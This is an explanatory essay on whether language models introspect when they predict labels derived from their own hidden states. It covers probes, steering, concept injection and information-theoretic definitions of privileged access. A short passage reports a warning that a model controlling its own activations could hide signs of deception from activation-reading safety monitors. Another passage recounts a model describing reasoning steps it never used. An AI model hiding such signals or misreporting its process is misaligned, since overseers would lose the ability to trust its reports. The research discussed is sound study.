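# Whether Reading a Label off a Language Model's Hidden States Counts as Introspection

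## Hidden states, readouts and reports about oneself

Introspection is awareness of one's own thoughts and other mental states. People seem to use it whenever they say what is on their mind, but theorists disagree about what it is. Some tie it closely to consciousness and others think it is an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). In the past few years, researchers have begun asking whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can introspect too. The models produce fluent sentences about themselves, but it is much harder to establish whether those sentences draw on anything happening inside the model.

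Unlike psychologists, researchers who study language models can record every number a model computes and change those numbers while it runs. This lets them define a label from the model's internal numbers and test whether the model can state it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that success on this test shows less than it appears to. The wider evidence is also unsettled. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of results from a related method and called them "fairly messy".

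### One sentence through a transformer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words so far. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To generate text, a program picks one word according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Some of the introspection experiments use ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. One of its sentences is "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We will assume that each of the ten words here is one token. The model looks up each token in a learned table and retrieves its embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. At this stage the surrounding words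 make no difference, so "her" has the same embedding in every sentence.

Context comes in with the layers. Today's large language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. One part, attention, compares the vector at a given position with the vectors at earlier positions, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of what it finds there. In this way the vector for "her" can pick up information from "baby" and "loved". The other part, a feedforward network, works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

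$$h \leftarrow h + \text{attention}(h,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{feedforward}(h)$$

(The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this running total the residual stream, a channel that every component reads from and adds to.

A hidden state is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position. For an input text *t*, it is written *h(t)*, with the layer and position left implicit. The numbers in the vector are often called activations. They depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed by training. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is modest by current standards, with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per hidden state. A ten-token sentence would give it 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million activations.

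Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The sentence above and its partner in ETHICS, "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", share their first five words, so their hidden states at those positions are identical at every layer. They differ from the sixth word onward. Only the last position has access to the whole sentence, so some experiments read the hidden state there, while others average over all positions.

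The output head, at the top of the stack, multiplies the final layer's vector at the last position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The whole computation from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. A language model produces everything it writes through this head, one token at a time, including any sentence that begins with "I feel" or "I was thinking of".

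### Reading hidden states and changing them

A readout is any function that maps hidden states to a label or an output. The output head is a readout that scores the whole vocabulary. Engineers can attach others, such as a classification head, which scores only a handful of categories. For example, they can build a sentiment classifier by adding a two-way head to a transformer and training it on reviews that people have marked as positive or negative.

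The ordinary output head can also produce the label, given a suitable prompt. Jurafsky and Martin give the model an unfinished statement about a sentence's sentiment, ending in "is:", then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and take the more probable one as the answer. The label is then a word that comes from the same output head as everything else the model writes.

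A probe is a readout that an experimenter attaches to a model from outside to study it. The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts one category if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), perhaps the first such work was in 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings to see what grammatical information the embeddings contained. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) put a separate linear classifier on every layer of a network to measure how easily the categories could be separated linearly at that layer.

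A linear probe may have the same formula as a classification head, but a classification head produces the system's output, whereas an experimenter can remove a probe without changing anything the model does. If a probe predicts sentiment accurately from *h(t)*, then *h(t)* contains information about sentiment. The probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses that information to produce its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, gives the same caution.

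An experimenter who wants the model itself to give the label has to convey what the label means, usually through in-context learning. The prompt contains a series of labeled examples followed by an unlabeled one, and the model continues the pattern. The weights don't change, and the examples affect the answer only by altering the hidden states at the positions after them. This method lets an experimenter teach a category that has no name, provided that the model can pick up the pattern.

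Steering is the most direct intervention. The experimenter picks a layer and adds a vector *v* to the hidden state there during the forward pass, with a factor α that sets the strength:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The later layers then process the altered state as they would any other. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to obtain *v*, which is to average the model's hidden states over each of two contrasting groups of texts and subtract one average from the other. If one group is about the sea and the other is not, the difference should point roughly in the direction of "sea". The size of *v*'s effect depends on the state the experimenter adds it to and on how the remaining layers process the sum.

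Steering matters for introspection because it can give two runs on the same text different hidden states. Normally, the text and the weights determine *h(t)*. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses a form of steering called concept injection, in which the experimenter adds a vector that represents a concept to the model's hidden states and asks the model whether it notices anything.

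### Making a label out of activations

Most of the argument about readouts concerns experiments without steering, in which the model processes a sentence and the experimenter turns the resulting hidden states into a label. The best-known method comes from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). It is based on neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live score computed from their own brain activity and learn to shift it.

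They run a sentence through the model and record the hidden states at one layer, at every token position. They average these into a single vector, written here as $\bar{h}(t)$. Then they choose a direction *w* in the space of hidden states and project the average onto it, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing:

$$a(t) = w \cdot \bar{h}(t)$$

This gives one score per sentence. Finally they cut the scores at the median, θ:

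$$y(t) = 1 \ \text{if}\ a(t) \geq \theta, \quad \text{otherwise}\ 0$$

For example, four sentences might score −1.2, −0.3, 0.5 and 2.1. The median is 0.1, so the labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Cutting at the median puts half the sentences in each bin, so blind guessing is right about half the time. Thousands of numbers per token have been reduced to one binary digit, and the sentences at 0.5 and 2.1 get the same label.

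The label's meaning, if it has one, depends on the direction *w*. Ji-An and colleagues chose directions in two ways. In the first, they trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict from the hidden states whether a sentence in ETHICS describes acceptable conduct, and used its weights as the direction. The label then records roughly whether the model represents the conduct as acceptable. It correlates with the dataset's verdict but can differ from it on a particular sentence. In the second, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. This procedure uses no human categories, and most of the directions it produced had no clear meaning.

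To get the model's answer, the experimenters wrote a prompt containing sentences and their labels. The instructions described each label as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence" and told the model to work out how the score was calculated. The prompt ended with a new sentence whose score was left blank. They compared the model's logits for the tokens "1" and "0" at the blank and took the token with the higher logit as the model's report.

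### Label, probe and report

The 0 or 1 attached to a sentence can come from the label, a probe's prediction or the model's self-report, and these are easy to confuse. The label is the result of applying the experimenter's recipe to the hidden state, so it cannot be wrong about that state. A probe's prediction is an outside classifier's guess at the label, and it can be wrong. The experimenter may train the probe on hidden states, or only on the input embeddings to test how well the words alone predict the label. The self-report is the model's own output, and it can also be wrong.

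Ji-An and colleagues use logistic regression in two roles, which is one source of confusion. They use it to find a direction and so define a label. They also use it as an "ideal observer", an outside classifier with full access to the activations, whose accuracy is the upper limit for any report. The model's own reports were much less accurate, so a hidden state can contain the information that determines a label without the model being able to report it.

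Suppose a model sees a few dozen labelled sentences and then gives the right label for most new ones, so that its reports mostly match the labels. Something in the model may represent the model's own state as lying on one side of the line, and the report may express that. Or the sentence may produce a hidden state that leads by ordinary computation to the token "1", without anything in the model representing that state as the model's own. The answers would be the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the model has introspected. Singh and colleagues support the second possibility by comparing the task with sentiment analysis, which also reads hidden states and which nobody regards as introspection.

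The difference affects how much we should believe what models say about themselves. Ji-An and colleagues cite an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model accurately described the steps it had used to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by five and round down, but when asked to add 36 and 59, it gave the right sum and then described steps it had not used. A reader could not have told from the two transcripts which account to trust. Lindsey makes the more general point that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation, the invention of a sincere-sounding explanation.

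How a self-report is produced matters because it affects whether the report will be accurate in cases no one has checked. Drivers trust a fuel gauge, which does not monitor itself, because someone has checked gauges of that type against real tanks. A report that a hidden state merely causes could be trusted in the same way, for the states and conditions in which someone has checked it. But people most want self-reports where no such check exists, for example on whether a model believed the answer it just gave. If the report is actually based on the text, it will agree with the hidden state only as long as the text does, and it will fail when the model's internal state differs from what its words suggest, which is when an honest report would be most useful.

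Some safety methods read a model's activations for signs of deception or other harmful behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues warn that a model able to monitor and control its own activations might learn to hide these signs.

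## The argument that a hidden-state label is just another readout

Singh and colleagues raise two objections to experiments in which a model predicts labels made from its own activations. The first is empirical. A classifier that sees only the words can often predict the same labels. The second is a matter of principle and would hold even if the first were wrong. If a model always correctly predicted a label that nobody could work out from the text, they would call this "trivial privilege" and say it still didn't show introspection.

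The argument is in an appendix to the May 2026 version of their paper and, more briefly, in the main text of the August revision. They don't number its steps, but it comes to this:

1. A language model computes every output from its hidden states.
2. A label that an experimenter defines over hidden states, *y = g(h(t))*, therefore has the same form as the label a sentiment classifier produces. Both are functions of *h(t)*.
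3. Sentiment classification is not introspection.
4. If two tasks call for the same kind of computation, success at one cannot show introspection unless success at the other does too.
5. So matching a label of the form *g(h(t))* does not by itself show introspection.

They leave step 4 implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. Step 1 is true of transformers by construction, since the text reaches the output head only through the hidden states. It holds for arithmetic and translation as much as for what a model writes about itself. The other steps are easier to judge with an example.

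### Two heads on one hidden state

Take a model whose hidden states have three numbers instead of thousands, and suppose that for some film review it computes *h* = (2, −1, 0.5). An engineer attaches two classification heads. The first has weights (1, 0, 0), and because the first number happens to track how favorable a text is, this head works as a sentiment classifier. The second has weights (0, 0, 1). It reads the third number, which corresponds to nothing that a reader could point to in the review. Each head computes a score *s* and turns it into a probability with the two-category version of softmax:

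$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The sentiment head scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The second head scores 0.5, which gives 0.62. If the engineer has the second head print "my third feature is high" whenever its probability is above one half, the printed sentence will be true of the model's own hidden state, and someone who had only the review could not have known it. But both heads use the same formula and differ only in the position of the 1 in their weights.

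One might complain that the engineer gave these heads their weights, whereas the models in the experiments of Ji-An and colleagues had to work out the label from examples. The learning can be ordinary too. Suppose the model has already seen four sentences, labeled in two ways:

| Sentence | Hidden state | Label from the third number | Sentiment label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, −0.4) | 0 | 1 |
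| B | (1, −1, 0.9) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (−1, −1, −0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 1, 0.7) | 1 | 0 |

A simple way to learn a label is to average the states of the sentences marked 1, average those marked 0, and subtract the second average from the first. For the label from the third number, this gives (0, 0, 0.8) − (0, 0, −0.6) = (0, 0, 1.4), which points in exactly the second head's direction. For sentiment, it gives (1, 0, 0.25) − (−1, 0, −0.05) = (2, 0, 0.3), which is close to the first head's direction. With the cutoff halfway between the two averages, the film review gets a 1 on both labels. Real models may not learn this way, but attention already computes weighted averages over earlier positions, so the procedure uses only the kinds of operations a transformer already has. This is what Singh and colleagues mean when they write that a model need not use different machinery here than on any other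 in-context task.

Step 2 leaves out a difference between the two heads. The sentiment head's answer is marked against the review, and the second head's against the model's internal state. Suppose someone changes the first number from 2 to −2 during the run and leaves the text unchanged. The sentiment head's probability falls to 0.12, which is now wrong because the review is still favorable. If they instead change the third number from 0.5 to −0.5, the second head's probability falls to 0.38, which is right because the state it labels has changed. However, this difference comes from the experimenter's marking scheme. The engineer could mark the first head against the first number, which would make it a "report" on an internal state without changing anything in the model. Step 2 therefore still seems right as a claim about how a model computes its answer.

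Step 3 seems obvious, but it may hold for a reason that doesn't carry over to the second head. Sentiment classification isn't introspection, because its output is about a review. The third number has no counterpart in the review, so the second head's output seems to be about the model. In the August revision, Singh and colleagues answer that a state can vary with a representation without being about it. A worn fan belt squeals, and the squeal carries information about the car's condition that nobody could get by studying the road, but it doesn't follow that the squeal represents the belt as worn. The second head's output carries information about the hidden state in the same way, and it would need something more to be a statement about that state.

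It is not always clear when that something more is present. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the recent experiments, considers a creature trained to make a sound when it sees red. Shown a red apple, the creature would make the same sound whether it was responding to the apple or to a representation of the redness of its own experience. The essay suggests that the difficulty is partly conceptual, since one representation might stand for both. Step 3 may therefore have no definite answer in some cases, though it does for a classifier of film reviews.

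### What counts as the same kind of success

Step 4 assumes that whether a report is introspective depends on how the system produces it. This is false under some definitions. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) criticizes one such definition, a "lightweight" one proposed by Comşa and Shanahan. Under it, a model introspects whenever it accurately describes one of its internal states and a causal process links the state to the description. The second head's printed sentence would then qualify, because it correctly describes the third number, which caused it. The sentiment head's "positive" would not qualify, even though the computation is identical, because it describes the review.

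Song and colleagues find this too weak and require the process to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their test still compares the system with an outsider and doesn't cover how the system produces its report. Lindsey's definition does. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) restates it as a requirement that the report arise from a representation of the internal state; a direct translation of the state into language is not enough. This requirement would exclude both heads. Singh and colleagues therefore agree with Lindsey on this condition but dispute whether his experiments show that it holds.

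Some of the disagreement is therefore about the word "introspection." *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical study of how AI researchers use mental vocabulary, notes that the word has acquired a technical sense in which a model introspects if it predicts or reports its own behavior better than an external model can. Readers can take a result that meets this definition as evidence of introspection in the ordinary sense. Singh and colleagues concede in the August revision that the researchers they examine define their targets functionally, but they object that phrases such as "introspective awareness" invite a stronger reading than the results support. The stronger reading matters because someone who hears that a system introspects will expect it to have access to many of its states, while the second head has access to one number.

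### The observer's ignorance

If the two heads do the same thing, something has to explain why the second looks like self-knowledge and the first doesn't. Singh and colleagues locate the whole difference in the observer. People have no direct view of a model's hidden states, so a label that depends on those states strikes them as privileged. In the example, a friend who reads the review can tell that it is favorable and will usually agree with the sentiment head. The friend has no way to guess the second head's answer. If the engineer then writes (2, −1, 0.5) on a slip of paper and hands it over, the friend can compute both answers with a pocket calculator. The second label has stopped being private, and nothing in the model has changed. (The friend could also have rerun the model, since text and weights together fix *h(t)*, so it takes some care to say what "not recoverable from the input"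 means.)

This explanation of why the task looks special is fair, but it would apply to people as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger, which others can only infer from a person's expression, words or physiological measurements. This asymmetry also depends on what other people can observe. Privileged access is always relative to another observer, and it is not trivial just because better instruments would remove it.

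The observer's ignorance is not the only thing that matters. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They gave it nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of one, and asked which one they had altered. The words gave no clue, so an observer with only the text would have been right one time in nine. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model did no better, at 11.1%, while a linear probe on its hidden states picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model's own answers were right 89.6% of the time. When the vector was added at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the same model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time.

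The comparison between the probes and the model somewhat favors the probes, since each learned from 288 labeled trials while the model answered without examples. Rubin and colleagues also chose the setting after looking at a wider range of them. But the comparison across conditions is enough for the point here. The observer knew equally little in every condition, yet the model's accuracy ranged from chance to almost 90%. In the example, the weights (0, 0, 1) can exist as a mathematical possibility without the model's own output depending on the third number. The model has to acquire that dependence, and whether it has is a fact about the model.

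The path could still be just a readout. Rubin and colleagues also tested the network before training, when its weights were random. A probe could already locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. Presumably nobody would credit a network of random weights with self-knowledge, yet its hidden states contained a usable trace of the alteration. Training might simply connect such a trace to the right digit.

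### Not shown, or shown not to be

The argument could be read as supporting either a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one, step 5, is that a correct hidden-state label does not show that the model introspects. The strong one is that a model which produces such a label is not introspecting. Most of what Singh and colleagues write supports only the weak conclusion. They say that a task of this kind "need not" involve special machinery, and that their findings leave open whether models have some introspective ability. But the May appendix also describes trivial privilege as "just ordinary forward-pass computation with an unusual readout", and the premises don't justify the word "just".

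The formula *y = g(h(t))* tells the experimenter how to mark the answers. It does not tell anyone how the model arrived at them, and in Ji-An and colleagues' setup the model answers in a fresh run, so it cannot simply be applying *g* to the stored state that defined the label. At least three mechanisms would give a correct 1 for the film review:

- The output depends directly on the third number, as in the second head.
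- The output depends on something that goes along with the third number. If in ordinary text the third number were always −0.5 times the second, weights of (0, −0.5, 0) would give the same score of 0.5 and the same probability of 0.62.
- A later layer computes a new quantity that records the third number as high. This record produces the answer, and other parts of the model use it too, for example to decide whether to check a result again.

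The second mechanism is a practical worry. Rubin and colleagues cite Tang and others, who found that models can report internal signals accurately by relying on correlated information, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance. An intervention also reveals the reliance in the example. If the experimenter sets the third number to −0.5 and leaves the second at −1, the right answer changes to 0, but a head with weights (0, −0.5, 0) still outputs 0.62, which is wrong.

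The same intervention cannot distinguish the direct readout from the mechanism with an internal record, because both would track the change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) names the two possibilities. In "first-order leakage", the altered state pushes the output toward certain words. If an experimenter disrupts a model's arithmetic, the model might write "something felt unusual about arithmetic" for the same reason it gets its sums wrong. In "second-order access", one part of the computation uses the state of another, so the report represents the change rather than merely resulting from it. Only second-order access could count as introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense.

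The August revision gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden-state vector exceeds a threshold. The film review's state has length √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 2.3. Adding 4 to the second number gives (2, 3, 0.5), with a length of about 3.6, so a threshold of 3 would catch the change. This rule could detect interventions reliably, and if each one lengthened the vector enough, its answers would match those of a genuine self-monitor on every trial.

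In the May version of their paper, Singh and colleagues held that no purely behavioral experiment could establish introspection, because introspection is a claim about mechanism. In the August version, they instead asked for experiments on which the two accounts predict different reports and, ultimately, for evidence about the model's internal organization. The later position seems better, because two mechanisms that produce the same reports on one set of trials may produce different ones on another. If a record of the third number did feed into other decisions, one would expect to see its effects in those decisions.

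### Whether the argument proves too much

A natural objection is that the same argument applies to people if "neural states" replaces "hidden states". A brain computes every report from neural states, including a person's report that she is hungry and her report that a review is favorable. Judging a review is not introspection, so by the same reasoning, saying that she is hungry would not show introspection either. If the argument implies that no human report could ever show introspection, something must be wrong with it.

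*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against attempts to explain away a language model's apparent mental states by saying that it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next token. Such an explanation counts against mental states only if it competes with a psychological one, and people generally accept that a single human action can have both a psychological and a neurophysiological explanation. Anyone who makes the argument must therefore either accept that it also debunks human minds or say why the two explanations exclude each other only in the case of language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the underlying mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" and compares it to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

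This objection defeats the strong conclusion. If a model's report cannot be introspective because it is forward-pass computation, then human reports cannot be introspective because they are neural computation. The weak conclusion survives because it can reasonably be applied to people too. A person's correct report that she is hungry does not show how she knows. *Introspection in LLMs*, a proposal about how to study the subject, assumes that introspection means the same thing in humans, animals and AI, though each may implement it differently. On that assumption, the standard of evidence should also be the same.

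Singh and colleagues can say that psychologists have tried to provide evidence about the mechanism behind human self-knowledge. They point to people who do equally well on a task but differ in how closely their confidence tracks their accuracy, and to prefrontal regions whose disturbance can disrupt confidence while leaving performance intact. They also cite research on animals that seemed to monitor their own uncertainty. Some researchers took this behavior as evidence of metacognition, others explained it without such monitoring, and progress came from combining behavioral with neural evidence. It is unclear how far these findings apply to human self-knowledge in general, but they do provide evidence about mechanism, which a correct label read from a language model's hidden states does not.

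This reply weakens the argument. If what is missing is evidence about mechanism, the comparison with sentiment analysis shows where the burden of proof lies, but it would hold whatever an investigation found. Even a model with an elaborate self-monitor would compute its reports from hidden states, and anyone could still write them as functions of *h(t)*. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that explanations at this level are uninformative because they can't be used to predict what a model will and will not do. The OLMo results support this complaint, because "it is all a readout of hidden states" was equally true of the early checkpoint at 11% and the released model at 90%.

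Researchers have begun to collect informative evidence. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had random weights on five attributes, including noise and price, and the model saw only which option was correct. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights. At an early checkpoint, its choices fitted the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report the weights.

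They then built 32 matched pairs of models, each with an accurate and an inaccurate reporter that chose equally well, and measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Comparing these patterns is a way to tell from a model's components, without reading its reports, whether a report shares a source with the behavior it describes.

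Atkinson and colleagues count a report as introspection if it is accurate and arises from the process it describes, and a shared source is evidence for the second condition. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* treats a shared source as an alternative to introspection. A model might use a single description, such as "the assistant likes risks", both to make choices and to describe the assistant, without examining itself. Singh and colleagues would presumably agree with the essay, since the second head also shares a source with the label it reports. On their view, showing that the right state caused the report is already hard, and it would still not settle whether the report is introspection.

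Removing the report would not settle the question either. Deleting the second head in the example removes the report and leaves the sentiment head working perfectly, which is a dissociation of a sort, but the same could be done to any classification head. Singh and colleagues ask for an intervention that disrupts a representation of the state, which is possible only if such a representation exists.

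### Reports that begin with "I"

Phrasing an output in the first person does not by itself change the mechanism that produces it. A chatbot that writes "I notice that something is off" seems different in kind from a sentiment classifier that prints "positive", but the engineer could have the second head print "I notice that my third feature is high" without changing the arithmetic behind it.

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett discussed a similar case, taken from Putnam, of a machine that prints "I am in state A" when it is in state A. The blog post *Dennett's 1969 account of introspective infallibility* (2011) reproduces the passage. The report comes straight from the state, without the machine first finding out which state it is in, and the only answer to how it knows is "by being in state A". Putnam likened this to a person saying "I am in pain" and contrasted it with "I have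 a fever" and "Vacuum tube 312 has failed", where it makes sense to ask how the speaker found out.

Singh and colleagues assume almost the reverse. They require something beyond a direct readout, whereas Putnam and Dennett treat direct readout as the pattern for a person's most secure self-knowledge and reserve monitoring for things like fevers. Accepting Putnam and Dennett's picture gives a reason to reject step 4, but it is less clear that the picture helps with hidden-state labels. Putnam had in mind functional states, which are defined by what the machine goes on to do. The third number in the example only feeds a readout, which makes it more like vacuum tube 312. Also, a machine of Putnam's kind can misprint its state but cannot misidentify it. Models asked for hidden-state labels are often wrong, in ways that look more like a failure to learn the category than a misprint.

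A hidden-state label does differ from a sentiment label in one respect. The correct answer depends on which model gives it, as the truth of "I am hungry" depends on who says it. Suppose a second model reads the same film review and computes (2, −1, −0.5). The right sentiment label is the same for both models, but the right label for the third number is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Even so, each model can get its own answer right simply by computing from its own state. It doesn't need a concept of itself to do this, just as a thermometer doesn't need one to show its own temperature.

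Answering questions addressed to "you" does not require a self-concept either. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of asking someone whether they would answer yes or no if asked whether Lincoln was the 14th president. The question is about the person's own future answer, but they settle it by thinking about Lincoln. The essay also argues that a model may have no reason to treat "I" as referring to itself, since models learn mostly from text that other people wrote, in which "I" refers to somebody else. Predicting what an assistant says next is much like predicting the next comment in a Reddit thread. Even if a model knew about its own hidden states, it would have no obvious reason to attribute that knowledge to the commenter whose words it was predicting.

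A report would come closer to needing a self-concept if the model had to distinguish its own states from someone else's. Suppose a model detects an anomaly in a conversation. It might locate the anomaly in its own processing, in the text, or in the writer's mind. The question in the essay is why the model should choose its own processing. Neither head in the example has to make that choice, nor does a model that fills in a 0 or a 1 after a list of labeled sentences.

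## What "not recoverable from the input" can mean

So far, the argument has assumed that nobody could work out certain labels from the text. Singh and colleagues make this their condition for privileged access, and in May 2026 they stated it formally. For a text *t*, its hidden state *h(t)* and a label *y*:

$$I(t;\,y)\ \text{is low}, \qquad I(h(t);\,y)\ \text{is high}$$

*I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No label computed from a fixed model's hidden states can satisfy both halves of the formula. The August revision instead states the condition in words, requiring that the label be determined by something about the model's internal state that is "not recoverable from the input alone". This avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't specify who is trying to recover the label or what they can use to do it.

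### Why the two halves conflict

Mutual information is the uncertainty about *y* beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(t;\,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid t), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

For a label cut at the median, each value has probability one half, so *H(y)* is 1 bit.

Now fix the model and the experimenter's recipe *g*. The forward pass involves no randomness. (Programs do pick the next token at random, but only after the output head, and the token then becomes part of the text.) Each text therefore has exactly one hidden state, and the recipe gives each hidden state exactly one label. Someone who knows the text and can carry out the computation has no uncertainty left about *y*, and neither does someone who knows the hidden state. Both remainders are zero, which leaves

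$$I(t;\,y) = H(y) = I(h(t);\,y)$$

With a median cut, both quantities are 1 bit, and anything that lowers one lowers the other. The same result follows from the data-processing inequality, which the May appendix cites. Under this inequality, processing a variable cannot add information about anything else. The hidden state *h(t)* is computed from the text *t*, so it can't contain more information about the label *y* than the text does. The text can't contain more than the hidden state either, because *y* is computed from *h(t)*.

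In the random-relabeling control, Singh and colleagues shuffle a dataset's human labels before training the probe that defines *y*. They say in a footnote in the May version that this brings the information between input and label to about zero. The shuffled labels do carry almost no information about new texts, but the model has to predict the trained probe's output. That output is still a fixed function of the text, so the information is still 1 bit, and shuffling only makes the function harder to find.

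### Four random bits

A small example shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose the input is four fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, and *y* is their parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose also that one of the model's hidden units holds the parity. The input and the hidden unit each determine *y*, so each carries 1 bit of information about it.

An outsider using a logistic classifier, like the one Ji-An and colleagues trained, can extract 1 bit of information about the answer from the hidden unit but none from the input. On the hidden unit, a weight of 20 and a constant of −10 give the right answer a probability above 0.9999 every time. On the raw bits, the classifier can only add up what each bit contributes separately, and no bit is informative by itself. For example, four of the eight strings that begin with 1 have odd parity, and so do four of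 the eight that begin with 0. The best weights are therefore all zero, so the classifier gives every string a probability of one half, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty.

A linear classifier can still beat chance on accuracy. The rule "odd if there is at most one 1, otherwise even" is a linear cutoff, and it gets 11 of the 16 strings right, failing on the string with no 1s and the four strings with three. A logistic classifier whose probabilities favored this rule would lose more on the five errors than it gained on the eleven correct answers, so the score in bits stays at zero. Whether the parity counts as partly recoverable therefore depends on the scoring as well as the classifier.

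With only four extra units, the outsider can also recover the label fully. The units detect at least one 1, at least two, at least three and all four, and the parity is the first unit's output minus the second's plus the third's minus the fourth's.

### Flipping a coin

One repair keeps the formula and changes the experiment. The conflict arises because the text determines the hidden state, so the experimenter can break that link by altering the hidden state at random. Let *b* be a coin flip, 0 or 1, and add a vector *v* at strength α only when it comes up 1:

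$$\tilde{h} = h(t) + b\,\alpha v, \qquad y = b$$

The text now contains no information about *y*, because the coin did not depend on it. The altered state contains nearly 1 bit about *y*, provided the change is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. An observer with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power would still have to guess *y*. Concept injection, Lindsey's method, can make a label unrecoverable from the input in this way, and Singh and colleagues grant that it does so by design. When Rubin and colleagues altered one of nine sentences, identifying which one took log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information, none of which was in the text.

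The text *t* has to include anything the model wrote before its answer. If the model writes a paragraph in the altered state first, that paragraph may reveal the alteration. For example, an injected "sea" vector might make the model write about waves and boats, and then anyone could infer the answer from the paragraph.

Under this repair, any alteration that the experimenter makes independently of the text is privileged. If a coin decides whether the third number in the film-review example is 0.5 or −0.5, that number is privileged, and the head that reads it is right every time. The cleanest way to satisfy the condition therefore produces only trivial privilege. Random alterations also leave out the states a model gets into by reading ordinary text, which are the ones people usually want to ask about.

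### An observer who lacks the weights

The other repairs leave the experiment alone and restrict the observer. Perhaps the most natural one is to let the observer see the text but not the model's weights. In the earlier example, two models read the same film review and computed 0.5 and −0.5 for the third number. An observer who has read the review but can't tell which model is answering has one bit of uncertainty about the label, while someone who sees the hidden state has none. Averaged over possible models as well as texts, the hidden state can therefore give more information about the label than the text does, so the condition can hold.

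This is close to the everyday idea of a private state, but it covers too much. The same observer can't predict exactly which word the model will write next, or how a particular sentiment head will label a lukewarm review, so every quirk of the model's ordinary behavior would count as privileged.

The privilege also shrinks as the observer learns. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure information relative to an agent that starts with limited knowledge and updates its beliefs on data. The information the agent gets from a variable is how much that variable reduces its average surprise, where the average uses the true frequencies of events. An agent with no prior view of how the variable bears on the label gets no information from it before seeing data. If its initial beliefs don't rule out the true relationship, its information approaches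 the ordinary mutual information as the data grow. An agent that had never heard of parity could still learn the labels of all sixteen strings by recording them in a table.

So the definition has to include the number of labeled examples, and a fair comparison would presumably give the outsider the same examples as the model. Even then, the outsider's failure is weak evidence that a label is private. Pimentel and Cotterell found that with very little data, their agent did worse using the rich vectors of BERT, an early transformer, than ignoring them, because it overfitted. An input-only classifier that fails after a few dozen examples may also have overfitted.

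Whether something is recoverable also depends on what else the observer may look at. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett and others that resembles the one with Gregor Samsa's washing machines. Its models had also learned random preferences, so no one could guess them from common sense. An observer limited to a single conversation could not recover these preferences, but one who watched enough of a model's choices could estimate them, which is how the experimenters measured them in the first place.

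### An observer of limited power

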